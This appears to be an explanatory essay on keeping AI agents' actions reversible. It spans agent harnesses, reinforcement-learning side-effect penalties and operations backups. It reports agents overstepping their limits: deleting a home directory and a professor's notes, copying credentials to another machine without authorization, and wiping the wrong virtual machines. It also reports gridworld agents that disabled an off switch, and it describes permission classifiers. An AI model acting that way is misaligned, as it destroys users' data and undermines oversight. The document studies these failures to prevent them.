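# Reversible actions and data preservation as defaults for AI agents

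## What the default asks of an agent

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop, with little or no human input between steps. People use agents to edit code, run commands, query databases and sort mail. All of these jobs give the agent access to existing data, and agents sometimes destroy data that nobody asked them to touch. One answer is a default rule for cases where the user gave no instruction. Under this rule, the agent leaves existing data in place, or keeps a copy before changing it, and prefers actions that the user can reverse.

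Stated this way, the rule is common sense, but applying it to a particular command in a particular folder is difficult. Understanding how an agent comes to run a command makes this easier.

### From a request to a command

A language model on its own produces only text. The harness makes an agent of it: this is the software around the model that offers it tools, runs its commands and can block an action, put a question to the user or keep a log. Michael Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request with a set of standing instructions and sends the whole text to the model. The model then writes either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request that the harness perform some operation, such as listing the files in a folder. After a tool call the harness performs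 the operation, appends the result to the text and queries the model again. The loop can run through hundreds of tool calls before the model writes a final message and control returns to the user. (Bolin calls the harness "the agent" as well. Usage in the trade is loose.)

Much of an agent's output is the changes its tool calls make to the machine, beyond the final message it writes. By the time a user reads "I tidied the folder," the deletions have already happened. The shell tool matters most here because it lets the model run almost any command the user could type, and files deleted by a shell command do not normally go to a trash folder.

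Harnesses limit this power in several ways. One is a sandbox, an enforced boundary on the files, networks and systems that an agent's commands can reach. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the Codex sandbox by default cuts off network access and confines file edits to the current workspace, though users can approve commands that run outside it. The Decoder reported that in a handful of cases, a later model, GPT-5.6, running with full access and no sandbox, mishandled the variable that holds the location of the user's home directory and wiped the directory. A boundary around the workspace should have stopped that command, but it doesn't protect the files inside the workspace, where the user's own work usually is.

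Permission checks can leave some of an agent's file changes unreviewed. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that, from August 14, 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans would start in a mode with far fewer permission prompts. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, explains that a classifier, a separate automatic reviewer, now evaluates actions and blocks those that look harmful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design in which file edits inside the project directory skip this check because the user can review them through version control. That reasoning doesn't apply to files outside version control, which have no earlier version to restore, so the agent's own care is their main protection.

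### What users leave unsaid

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. He returned to a message that the agent had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of class notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. Baude had presumably not told the agent to keep the notes, and hardly anyone would think to. When people make requests of each other, both sides take many constraints for granted, too many to list with each task.

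An agent therefore has to interpret what the user leaves unsaid. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) attributes part of that model's misbehavior in coding work to its assumption that it could do anything not "explicitly and unambiguously prohibited." (OpenAI reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior in a simulation on internal tasks.) Anthropic built its classifier on the opposite assumption. The user's words establish what the agent may do, and anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Under that rule, "clean up my branches" does not authorize a batch deletion, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an order.

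The strict reading would make agents nearly useless if it applied to every step, because agents also choose on their own which files to open and which tests to run. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, favors letting the agent act. In one of its sample prompts, phrases like "can you..." count as instructions to do the work. In another, the agent proceeds by itself unless a step is "clearly destructive or irreversible." The two companies differ over how to interpret a question, but they are closer in their view that an agent should become careful when the user could lose something. The main argument for the default is that deleting a needed file can destroy months of work, while keeping an unneeded one uses some disk space and perhaps requires one more message.

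The word "clearly" leaves a gap, though, because an agent that holds back only from clearly destructive commands will run many others that are also destructive. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to models, is more cautious. It lets the maker of a tool label it as destructive or merely additive, and it treats a tool without a label as potentially destructive (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The labels are only hints, since a dishonest maker can mark a tool as read-only and have it delete files anyway. But an agent in doubt is right to assume, as the standard does, that an action may be destructive.

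### The default as habits

In daily work, an agent follows the default through a few habits, several of which involve Git, the most common version control program. Git records successive versions of a project's files as commits and organizes them into parallel lines called branches. Teams usually synchronize these with a shared remote copy.

- Delete no file, record, branch or machine that the user did not ask to have removed. If something looks abandoned, mention it and leave it.
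- Do not rewrite shared history. The default rules of Claude Code's auto mode, parts of which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, list force-pushing (overwriting the remote copy with one's own version) and deleting remote branches as destructive. The rules direct the agent's commits to a new branch instead.
- Copy before overwriting. This applies with most force to files that have no recorded earlier version.
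- Work on a branch or a duplicate. The sample prompt from OpenAI counts separate working copies and draft proposals among the steps that an agent may take freely, because the original stays as it was.
- Ask when the loss would be permanent, and ask about something definite. Model Context Protocol gives the example of a user who wants old files gone: before anything happens, the program shows a list of what the agent is about to delete.

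OpenAI advises developers to have the agent finish all the work that is already authorized before it asks questions, so that the user approves a concrete result. This fits the default well because an agent can search a folder, sort its contents and list candidates for deletion without putting any file at risk.

### Destructive, irreversible, unrequested, unauthorized

An act can easily deserve one of these words without deserving the others. People tend to use them as if they were the same complaint when describing an agent's mishap, probably because the worst mishaps deserve all of them.

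A destructive operation deletes or overwrites existing data or state, whatever its name suggests. Saving a new draft over an old one is destructive. Deleting a folder of compiled files when the user says "delete the build folder" is also destructive, but it is fine because the user asked for it and the next build will recreate the files. A requested deletion can be fine even if it is permanent, as when someone wants old customer records gone for good.

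An action is irreversible when nobody can restore the earlier state with the means at hand and a known amount of effort. That depends on the surroundings, such as backups, as much as on the command. Baude got his files back from Dropbox, so what happened to him was destructive and unrequested but reversible. In another case, the finished edit of a Swedish television season disappeared from a production server, the backup system failed, and the makers had to cut the season again from raw footage. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* relays a newspaper's anonymous sources, who blamed an AI agent, while the broadcaster blamed "the human factor." The case is weak evidence about agents, but it illustrates how much the harm from a deletion depends on a working backup. An action can also be irreversible without destroying anything.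 Anthropic describes an agent that set out to share a debugging script through an outside service. The user would have kept every file but could not have undone the disclosure to anyone who had read the script.

An unrequested act is one that the user did not ask for and the task did not need. Reversibility only reduces the harm of such an act. Suppose an agent asked to fix a bug also moves the user's notes into a new folder called "archive." One command moves them back, but the user still loses half an hour looking for them and would have preferred that the agent leave them alone.

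An act is unauthorized when the agent lacks permission for it from the user or from whoever owns the thing affected. Many acts that nobody requests are still covered by general permission. For example, users don't ask an agent to install the software packages a project already lists, and Anthropic exempts this from its block rules. A requested act can also be unauthorized, as when a user asks an agent to delete a colleague's branch. An unauthorized act doesn't have to delete anything. In a case reported by OpenAI, a user wanted GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of its family, to keep a data-processing job running. The agent searched hidden folders for stored login credentials and copied them to another machine without the user's authorization.

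In another case from the same system card, a user authorized an agent to delete three remote virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a server. The agent could not find machines with those names where it looked, so it ran its cleanup on three different ones, killing active processes and forcibly removing working copies of code. It later conceded that uncommitted work, meaning changes not yet recorded in version control, may have been lost on one of them. Permission to delete particular things does not extend to similar things, so the agent had no permission to run its cleanup on these machines.

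### "Clean up this project folder"

For example, a user might type "clean up this project folder" and turn to other work. The folder holds build output, which a program generated from the source code, and an old Git branch that nobody has touched for months. It also holds a notes file and a local database full of test records, neither of which Git is tracking.

OpenAI warns that an instruction as simple as "clean the folder" can "mask dangerous operations," and lists commands an agent might use. One of them, `git clean -xfd`, closely matches the wording of the request. It deletes everything in the folder that Git does not track, including files on the project's ignore list. Here it would remove the build output, which the user surely wants gone, but also the notes and the database, which Git has no copy of. The old branch would survive. Another listed command, `rm -rf`, deletes a folder and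 everything in it without confirmation. Run on the whole project, it would delete the branch too.

To do better, the agent has to judge whether an operation is destructive, whether anyone could restore the data, whether it has the authority to remove the target, and whether a safer method would achieve the same result. The answers differ for each item in the folder.

| Item | After deletion | Does "clean up" cover it? | Safer route |
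|---|---|---|---|
| Build output | A new build recreates it, if the build still works | Very likely | Check for handmade files inside, then delete |
| Old branch | Commits that exist nowhere else become hard to find and may later disappear | Doubtful; a colleague may own it | Report its age and contents, and ask |
| Untracked notes | Gone, unless a backup exists | No | Leave in place |
| Local database | Gone, except for what a script can reload | No | Leave in place, or export a copy before any change |

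An agent has to judge whether a command is destructive by what the command does. Anthropic describes a classifier that is instructed to treat a chain of commands as one action and, when an agent runs a script it has written, to evaluate what the script does. The agent can often check what Git has recorded, or whether a backup exists, to find out if the data could be recovered. When it can't find out, it should assume that the loss would be permanent.

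Ownership looks like the hardest of these judgments. An agent can normally remove files it created during the task, but to remove anything else it needs a reason grounded in what the user said. Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of error, and both could happen in this folder. An agent that deletes the notes because they look like clutter is overeager, because it knows what it is deleting and goes beyond what the user would approve. An agent that deletes the database because it believes the build generated it has made an honest mistake. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its classifier identified the risky action but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, it
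 took "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes) as permission to force-push. This pattern rests on about nine cases, since the test set held only 52 real overeager actions and the classifier missed 17% of them.

A safer route can make the agent's other judgments less critical, because a wrong guess about what the user meant won't lose any data. But safer routes also have drawbacks. Moving the database to a holding folder is reversible, but it would break any program that expects to find the database in its old place. For this request, the sensible course is to delete the build output, leave the branch, the notes and the database where they are, and end with one message that lists what the agent kept and asks whether the user wants any of it deleted.

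## Side effects and reversibility in reinforcement learning

Years before language models ran commands on people's computers, reinforcement learning researchers were studying how a machine can do a job without damaging things that nobody mentioned. Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually shifts toward actions that bring more of it. Most of the agents in these experiments only move around a small grid, but their problem resembles the one in the project folder. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) mentions an agent that has to remove a computer virus without deleting files unnecessarily.

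### A reward that names only the goal

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states $S$, which are all the ways the environment can be, and a set of actions $A$. A transition function gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function $r$ assigns a number to each step. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, so later rewards count for less. The agent looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total discounted reward.

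Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the far side of a room and 0 for everything else, and a vase stands on the shortest path. Walking around the vase delays the reward by a step or two, while breaking it carries no penalty, so the best policy breaks it. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) cites an earlier warning from Amodei and colleagues that an objective covering one part of the world gives every other part a value of zero, so an agent may do a lot of damage for a tiny gain on its task.

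Designers could add a penalty for the vase, then for the rug and the cat, but they would cover only the damage they had thought of. They could also forbid the agent to do anything irreversible. That rule would stop an agent from making an omelette, because nobody can unbreak an egg. Krakovna and colleagues instead subtract a general penalty from the reward at each step:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

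Here $s'$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and $\beta$ weights the penalty. With a suitable $\beta$, the penalty for breaking the vase outweighs the benefit of saving a step or two, while the penalty for breaking the eggs stays below the reward for the omelette. The difficulty is choosing $d$ and $s'$.

### Counting what the agent can no longer reach

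One candidate for $d$ is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ needs to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a separate discount factor for reachability. If no path exists, the value is 0. Without discounting, and in a world without chance, any path at all gives a value of 1. The unreachability measure is then $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$.

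Under this measure, any irreversible action makes the baseline unreachable and gets the maximum penalty of 1, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. In a gridworld with a box in the way, the agent can push the box down into a corner, where it stays stuck, or take a slightly longer path and push it to the right. Even after pushing it to the right, the agent can't restore the exact starting position, because moving the box back leaves the agent on the wrong side of it. Both pushes get the same penalty, so the agent takes the shorter path and jams the box in the corner.

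Relative reachability fixes this by looking at every state instead of only the baseline:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\, 0\big)$$

For each state $s$, the formula compares how reachable $s$ is now with how reachable it is from the baseline. It averages the losses in reachability over all states, counting any gain as zero. A box in the corner rules out more future positions than a box on the right, so the penalty is larger, and agents with this penalty took the safe path.

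For example, the formula can be applied to a folder with three files, where the state is the set of files present and there are $2^3 = 8$ possible states. The baseline is the untouched folder, from which the agent could reach all eight states by deleting files. Reachability is either 0 or 1, and the agent cannot recreate a permanently deleted file.

| Action | Sets still reachable | Relative reachability penalty | Unreachability penalty |
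|---|---|---|---|
| Move one file to a trash folder | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Permanently delete one file | 4 | 4/8 = 0.5 | 1 |
| Permanently delete two files | 2 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 1 |
| Permanently delete all three | 1 | 7/8 = 0.875 | 1 |

After one permanent deletion, the agent can reach only the four sets of files that exclude the deleted one. Without discounting, moving a file to the trash carries no penalty because the agent can put it back. Discounting adds a small penalty for the step needed to restore it. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, and one step to trash or restore a file, the penalty is about 0.005 for the move and about 0.495 for the permanent deletion. That ratio seems about right for a file that takes a moment to restore.

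The table also shows a weakness in the measure. The penalty for deleting $k$ files is $1 - (1/2)^k$, however many files the folder holds. In a folder of a thousand, deleting the first ten files adds 0.999 to the penalty and deleting the other 990 adds less than 0.001, so the measure barely distinguishes losing ten files from losing all of them. It also treats a doctoral thesis and a log file alike. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states differently, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback, because people care much more about some states than others.

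### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner and colleagues measure the loss of options by how much an action changes what the agent could achieve if it had some other goal. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$. For each one, $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward that the agent could earn by taking action $a$ in state $s$ and pursuing $R_i$ as well as possible from then on. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

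$$P(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

The agent then learns from a reduced reward $r'$, in which $Z$ measures how much the agent could earn across all the auxiliary goals if it did nothing at this step:

$$r' = r - \lambda\,\frac{P}{Z}, \qquad Z(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$$

The method is called attainable utility preservation (AUP). Dividing by $Z$ removes the effect of the auxiliary rewards' arbitrary size. The weight $\lambda$ roughly reflects how much the designer distrusts the main reward $r$.

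Surprisingly, the auxiliary rewards don't have to mean anything. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to prevent the side effect in a test with a crate that could get stuck in a corner. Their explanation is that damage usually interferes with many goals at once. Spilled paint, for example, hinders every goal that needs a clean floor, so the agent can protect the designer's real goal without knowing what it is. They speculate that in larger worlds, a few auxiliary goals related to the task would also prevent side effects.

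In these gridworlds, reaching the goal ends the episode and rules out any further auxiliary reward, so $P$ equals $Z$ and the net reward for success is $1 - \lambda$. When the weight $\lambda$ was above 1, the agent never finished the task.

Relative reachability is close to a special case of AUP, with one auxiliary goal for each state. The larger difference is that relative reachability penalizes only losses, while AUP also penalizes gains. Turner and colleagues include gains because an agent that expects to be switched off can achieve more by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage that. In their off-switch test, the agents with a loss-only penalty disabled the switch. However, penalizing gains also discourages useful change. By the same logic, an agent would be penalized for making a backup, because a backup adds options.

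### Three baselines and the behavior they encourage

The most natural baseline is the starting state, which works as long as only the agent changes the environment. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can bring it back, so the agent is penalized for a change it didn't cause. Under both relative reachability and attainable utility, the agent took the dish off the belt. This is interference, in which the agent prevents a change unrelated to its task. Under the cruder unreachability measure, the agent left the sushi alone, but only because the exact starting state was out of reach whatever it did, so the penalty never varied. On a computer, the starting-state baseline would give an agent a reason to block a colleague's deletion or a scheduled purge of old logs.

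The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer still eats the sushi in that state, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose a vase is about to fall off the end of the belt and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so every further step with an intact vase counts as a deviation and is penalized. The agent can stop the penalties by putting the vase back on the belt. With discounted relative reachability, the agent did this as soon as it had collected its reward. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. An agent that rescues a file from a temporary folder just before a script empties it would have the same reason to put the file back. The undiscounted version does not penalize lifting the vase, because that action is reversible, so the agent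 has no penalty to avoid by putting the vase back.

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares the current state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized for each effect once, when it acts, and gains nothing by reversing the effect later. Every measure that Krakovna and colleagues combined with this baseline passed the vase test. The baseline alone misses delayed effects, though. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is already part of the baseline. An inaction rollout fixes this by simulating what would follow if the agent did nothing from now on, once from the actual state and once from the baseline.

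Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five gridworlds, each built to provoke a particular fault. The agents had to avoid jamming a crate, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on its belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. Only full AUP, with the stepwise baseline and rollouts, passed all five tests. AUP with the starting-state baseline blocked the pallet and disabled the switch, AUP with the inaction baseline put the vase back, and AUP without rollouts disabled the switch. Relative reachability in its original form failed the switch and vase tests, but Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five if it used their baseline and also counted gains.

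These results show that particular designs avoid particular known faults. Krakovna and colleagues call this a bare minimum and expect there are bad incentives they haven't considered. They also chose $\beta$ for each gridworld by trying eight values and keeping the one that did best on a hidden score of what the designer really wanted, and no such score exists for a stranger's laptop.

"Doing nothing" is an awkward baseline for measuring side effects. If an agent driving along a winding road does nothing, the car crashes and any coffee in it spills, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling the coffee while driving. Similarly, stopping halfway through converting a database to a new format may do more damage than any other choice.

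### Side effects as obstacles to the next task

These penalties rest on an intuition that options are worth keeping. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from a reason: a broken vase matters because someone may want to put flowers in it later. They treat the current task as the first of two and reward the agent for how well it could do an unknown second one:

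$$r_{aux}(s_T) = \beta\, D(s_T) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s_T), \qquad V_i^*(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right]$$

Each future task $i$ has probability $F(i)$ and consists of reaching a goal state, which takes the best policy $N_i(s)$ steps from state $s$. The experiments treat all goal states as equally likely. The factor $D$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before that. Plain reversibility is the special case in which the only future task is to return to the starting state.

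By itself, this reward encourages interference, since sushi that a customer has eaten can't be used in later tasks. Krakovna and colleagues say an interference incentive exists if, with the task reward set to zero, some policy earns more auxiliary reward than the baseline policy. In their two-state example, the first state changes irreversibly into the second unless the agent prevents it. The agent has an incentive to prevent the change whenever $F(0) > (1-\gamma)F(1)$, where $F(0)$ and $F(1)$ are the probabilities that the future task requires the first or the second state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent interferes unless tasks that need the second state are at least a hundred times as likely as tasks that need the first.

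Krakovna and colleagues' solution adds an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy from the start. Both agents attempt the future task, and the real agent earns the reward only once both have reached the goal, so $V_i^*$ becomes $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\,N_i(s'))}]$. The real agent therefore earns nothing for preserving an option that would have disappeared anyway. They prove that this removes interference incentives in deterministic environments, where it gives the same incentives as relative reachability. They leave stochastic environments to future work.

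They compared four agents in gridworlds. The table gives the average number of faults per episode.

| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box jammed | Two-coin world: boxes jammed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The coin world is the most instructive for file deletion. The agent has to collect coins, which disappear when it picks them up, and boxes stand in the way. Collecting a coin already makes it impossible to return to the start, so an agent rewarded only for being able to return loses no further reward by jamming the boxes, and it does so to save time. A coding agent with the same reward would have no reason to spare any other file once a user had asked it to delete one permanently.

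The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues also reverses a recommendation, now preferring a baseline that runs from the start to the stepwise baseline. In its main example, an agent opens the door to leave a house, and if the door stays open, the wind knocks over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the coming breakage when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. A baseline that runs from the start gives it a reason to close the door. But closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the belt both return the world to what it would have been without the agent, so the formula doesn't distinguish welcome corrections from unwelcome ones. An agent deleting its own temporary files after a job is an example of a welcome correction.

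### Learning what can be undone

The penalties assume that the agent can work out which states are reachable. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains two policies side by side so that the agent can learn this from experience. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy tries to return the world to its starting condition. Before each action, the algorithm checks the action's value under the reset policy, $Q_{reset}(s,a)$. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one 0, this value is the estimated probability that the reset will succeed. When it falls below a threshold, the algorithm cancels the action and the reset policy takes over.

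The method was meant to spare people from resetting robots by hand. In a small gridworld, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without lengthening training. In a simulated task where an arm pushes a puck, the method eventually reached the usual reward with half the manual resets. With a simulated running robot that could jump off a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many and earned a higher reward. But early in training, the reset policy is imperfect and still lets some irreversible actions through. A few such mistakes are tolerable in a robotics lab, but not when an agent is working on a user's only copy of a database.

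*Learning the Arrow of Time* (Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) trains a function $h$ on sequences of states from an agent that acts at random. Training pushes $h$ to increase from each state to the next, while a second term keeps it from changing too much. As a result, $h$ rises with changes that happen in only one direction but stays flat when a change happens equally often in both directions, because the increases and decreases cancel out. The penalty on a step is then $\beta \cdot \max(h(s_t) - h(s_{t-1}),\, 0)$.

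In a grid with vases, $h$ stayed level while the agent walked around, but rose by roughly the same amount each time a vase broke. It therefore kept rising as the damage accumulated, whereas relative reachability levels off after a few losses. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, $h$ rose sharply when the agent pushed a box against a wall.

The method has weaknesses that would matter on a computer. When Rahaman and colleagues added a clock to the state, $h$ partly tracked the clock, and computers contain many timestamps and growing logs that it could track in the same way. The training data also have to come from unskilled behavior, because a record of someone repairing pottery would teach $h$ that vases start out broken and end up whole. Random actions avoid this bias, but they explore complicated worlds poorly, and letting an agent type random commands into a working system is too risky.

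According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), a method by Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) learns which actions are reversible from the order in which observations occur, and uses this to steer the agent away from irreversible ones.

### From gridworlds to a user's files

Several habits in the practical default have counterparts in this research. Copying a file before overwriting it keeps the earlier state reachable. Keeping a notes file that the current job doesn't need is an example of future-task reasoning. Asking the user resembles a method by Zhang and colleagues (2018), in which the agent asks a supervisor before changing features of the world it doesn't have permission to change. The research also points to a gap in the default. An agent told only to preserve data might copy records that a colleague is deliberately erasing, which would be interference.

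Few papers appear to apply the penalties directly to language models that use tools. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the AUP penalty but replaces its value functions with scores from separate evaluators. Most other recent papers sort or score actions by how reversible they are without computing what remains reachable.

The size of the state space is one likely reason. Exact relative reachability compares all pairs of states, and the state of a laptop includes the contents of every file on it. In the 2020 experiments, the exact method ran out of memory in a gridworld with three boxes and three coins. A small neural network could handle that world, but the agent using it still caused about one side effect per episode. AUP doesn't need to compare all states, but the version that learned without a simulator trained for 6,000 episodes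 on each tiny grid, while a coding agent usually gets one attempt at a user's folder.

The inaction baselines also need a model of what would happen if the agent did nothing, for which Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect simulator in 2018. A language model can roughly predict what common commands do, but a command can start a script that the model hasn't read. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, point out that even a database query beginning with SELECT, which normally only reads data, can call functions that do more than read. Without a reliable model, designers can save the environment and test actions in it. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) runs alternative actions from the same saved state and trains a controller on the outcomes. This comes close to a rollout, but it requires an environment that the designers can save and resume, so it suits training better than use in a live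 mailbox.

*POLAR* (2026) instead searches the agent's tools for calls that would reverse or compensate for a proposed call. An exact inverse gets full credit, adjusted for how well founded the annotation is. A compensating call gets less, depending on what it fails to restore, and an effect on the outside world gets none. The search depends on the quality of the annotations, but it doesn't require a list of states.

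*Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that only better tools or a different order of work can make an agent's actions easier to undo, not a better model or prompt. For actions already taken, this is almost true by definition. But a better model can still help beforehand by moving a file to the trash instead of permanently deleting it.

Tasks that call for permanent change pose a different problem. A user who wants old customer records permanently deleted is asking for a loss of reachability. Because the formulas don't account for permission, that deletion receives the same penalty as an accidental deletion of the same records, and only the reward for the task can outweigh it. Language-model agents can at least refer to the user's words, and some of the newer designs account for authorization. *Agents' Last Doubt* includes a term for the probability that an irreversible action goes through without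 the required authorization, so an authorized deletion does not count as a failure. *CASEL* (2026) uses reversibility to determine which ways of proceeding are open, not to scale a penalty. For example, an agent may try out a reversible change in a sandbox, while an irreversible one can be submitted for approval but never given a trial run.

Reachability also depends on who is trying to restore the earlier state. The formula for $R$ uses the best policy available to the agent. If only an administrator has a backup, the agent can't restore the file but the user's company can. Conversely, an agent may keep a copy in a temporary folder that the user would never think to search. Waghmare and Sufi address this by defining reversibility relative to a named person or program, and they set three conditions for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the named party must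 be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. They sort actions into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. Assigning these classes takes judgment. When Sufi reviewed 148 tools with the help of AI suggestions, his ratings matched the draft labels for only 75.

Their experiments also show why restoring the starting state is a poor goal in a shared workspace. An agent edited a file, someone else changed a separate paragraph, and the agent's edit was then undone in different ways. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original file in all four versions of the test, but erased the other person's work each time. A merge that removed only the agent's edit preserved that work, and when both edits fell on the same line, it stopped and left the file alone. The tests were small and artificial, but they show the same fault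 as the sushi belt example, since a comparison with the starting state rates the restored file as perfect even though a colleague's work is lost.

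## How operations engineers handle destructive changes

Operations engineers keep online services running, and they routinely run commands that can destroy data, such as those that rebuild a database server or purge closed accounts. They base their working practices on the assumption that someone will eventually run the wrong command. Agents are starting to do some of this work, so it matters which of these practices agents can follow and which depend on the engineer being human.

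### The GitLab database loss

In January 2017, GitLab.com, which hosts software projects, kept its data on a primary database server. A secondary server held a continuously updated copy and could take over if the primary failed. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains how an engineer who meant to delete the data on the secondary deleted it on the primary instead.

That evening a surge of activity, partly spam, overloaded the primary. The secondary fell behind, and the primary discarded the logs that the secondary needed to catch up. The engineers had to rebuild the secondary by emptying its data folder and copying everything again, but the copying program hung without a useful error message. At about 23:30 UTC an engineer guessed that leftover files were blocking it and went to empty the folder again, but ran the command on the primary by mistake. The engineer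 noticed and stopped the command after a second or two, by which time about 300 GB had been deleted.

The copying program was working normally. It waits silently until the primary starts sending data. A colleague who wasn't there that evening knew this, but it wasn't in the company's written instructions.

GitLab had several ways to get the data back, and most of them failed.

| Recovery method | What happened |
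|---|---|
| Daily database export to cloud storage | The storage was empty. The export program was too old for the database and stopped with an error, and the receiving mail server rejected the error notices |
| Daily snapshots of whole disks | GitLab had never switched them on for the database servers because it trusted its other methods |
| The secondary server | The engineers had already emptied it |
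| Daily snapshot for the test system | It worked, but it was almost 24 hours old |

By luck, an engineer had taken an extra snapshot at 17:20 to load into the test system. Copying that data back took about 18 hours because the test machines had slow disks. GitLab lost the database changes made after the snapshot, which it estimated at 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The code survived in separate storage, and GitLab used it to recreate the missing projects in a basic form. According to the postmortem, nobody had tested the backups because nobody was responsible for doing so.

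### Practices and the mistakes they catch

A backup is unproven until someone restores data from it. *Data Integrity*, a chapter of Google's book on running large services, recommends continuous, automated trial restores of the full data, because a recovery process can break at any time after its last successful test. A single trial restore would have revealed that GitLab's backup storage was empty. The chapter also warns against treating a synchronized copy as a backup, since a mistaken deletion is likely to reach every copy before anyone can isolate it. Google's engineers had already simulated large data losses many times when Gmail lost a large amount of user data in 2011, and they recovered more than 99% of it from tape sooner than they had estimated.

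With soft deletion, the system marks data as deleted and hides it from users, but destroys it only after a retention period, commonly 15 to 60 days. In Google's experience, most hijacked accounts and data problems come to light within 60 days, so a longer period may add little. A trash folder mainly protects users from their own mistakes, while soft deletion underneath it mainly protects them from developers' mistakes. Google traces its most devastating sudden deletions to developers who were working on deletion code in systems they didn't know well, and an agent in an unfamiliar project is in much the same position.

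Deletion protection is a setting that stops a system from deleting something until someone turns the setting off. Being blocked makes people look again, which catches commands aimed at the wrong target. After its accident, GitLab chose to focus on quick recovery rather than on blocking dangerous commands, arguing that a safer `rm` command would do nothing about corrupted disks or the many other ways to lose data. That is a good argument for backups, but a company can have both backups and deletion protection. Google's Blobstore storage service keeps customers from deleting stored data directly, and its built-in soft deletion has repeatedly saved them from worse losses.

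A dry run reports what a command would do without doing it. For example, `git clean -n` lists the files that `git clean` would delete. This lets users catch commands that match more than they expected. A dry run might have helped at GitLab, where database files were deleted on the wrong server. The engineers had already emptied the secondary's folder, so a long list of database files would have suggested that they were on the wrong server. After the incident, GitLab planned to change its command prompt to show more clearly which server engineers were using.

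Two-person approval requires a second person to check a change before anyone carries it out. It catches mistaken beliefs, which are hard to notice in oneself. At GitLab, the absent colleague could have explained that the copying program was only waiting, and the engineer would have had no reason to empty the folder again.

Separating test systems from production, the live systems that customers use, lets engineers make mistakes on a copy. The separation has to cover connections to other systems as well as data. GitLab removes webhooks, which send automatic messages to other systems, from its test copy so that tests can't send real messages.

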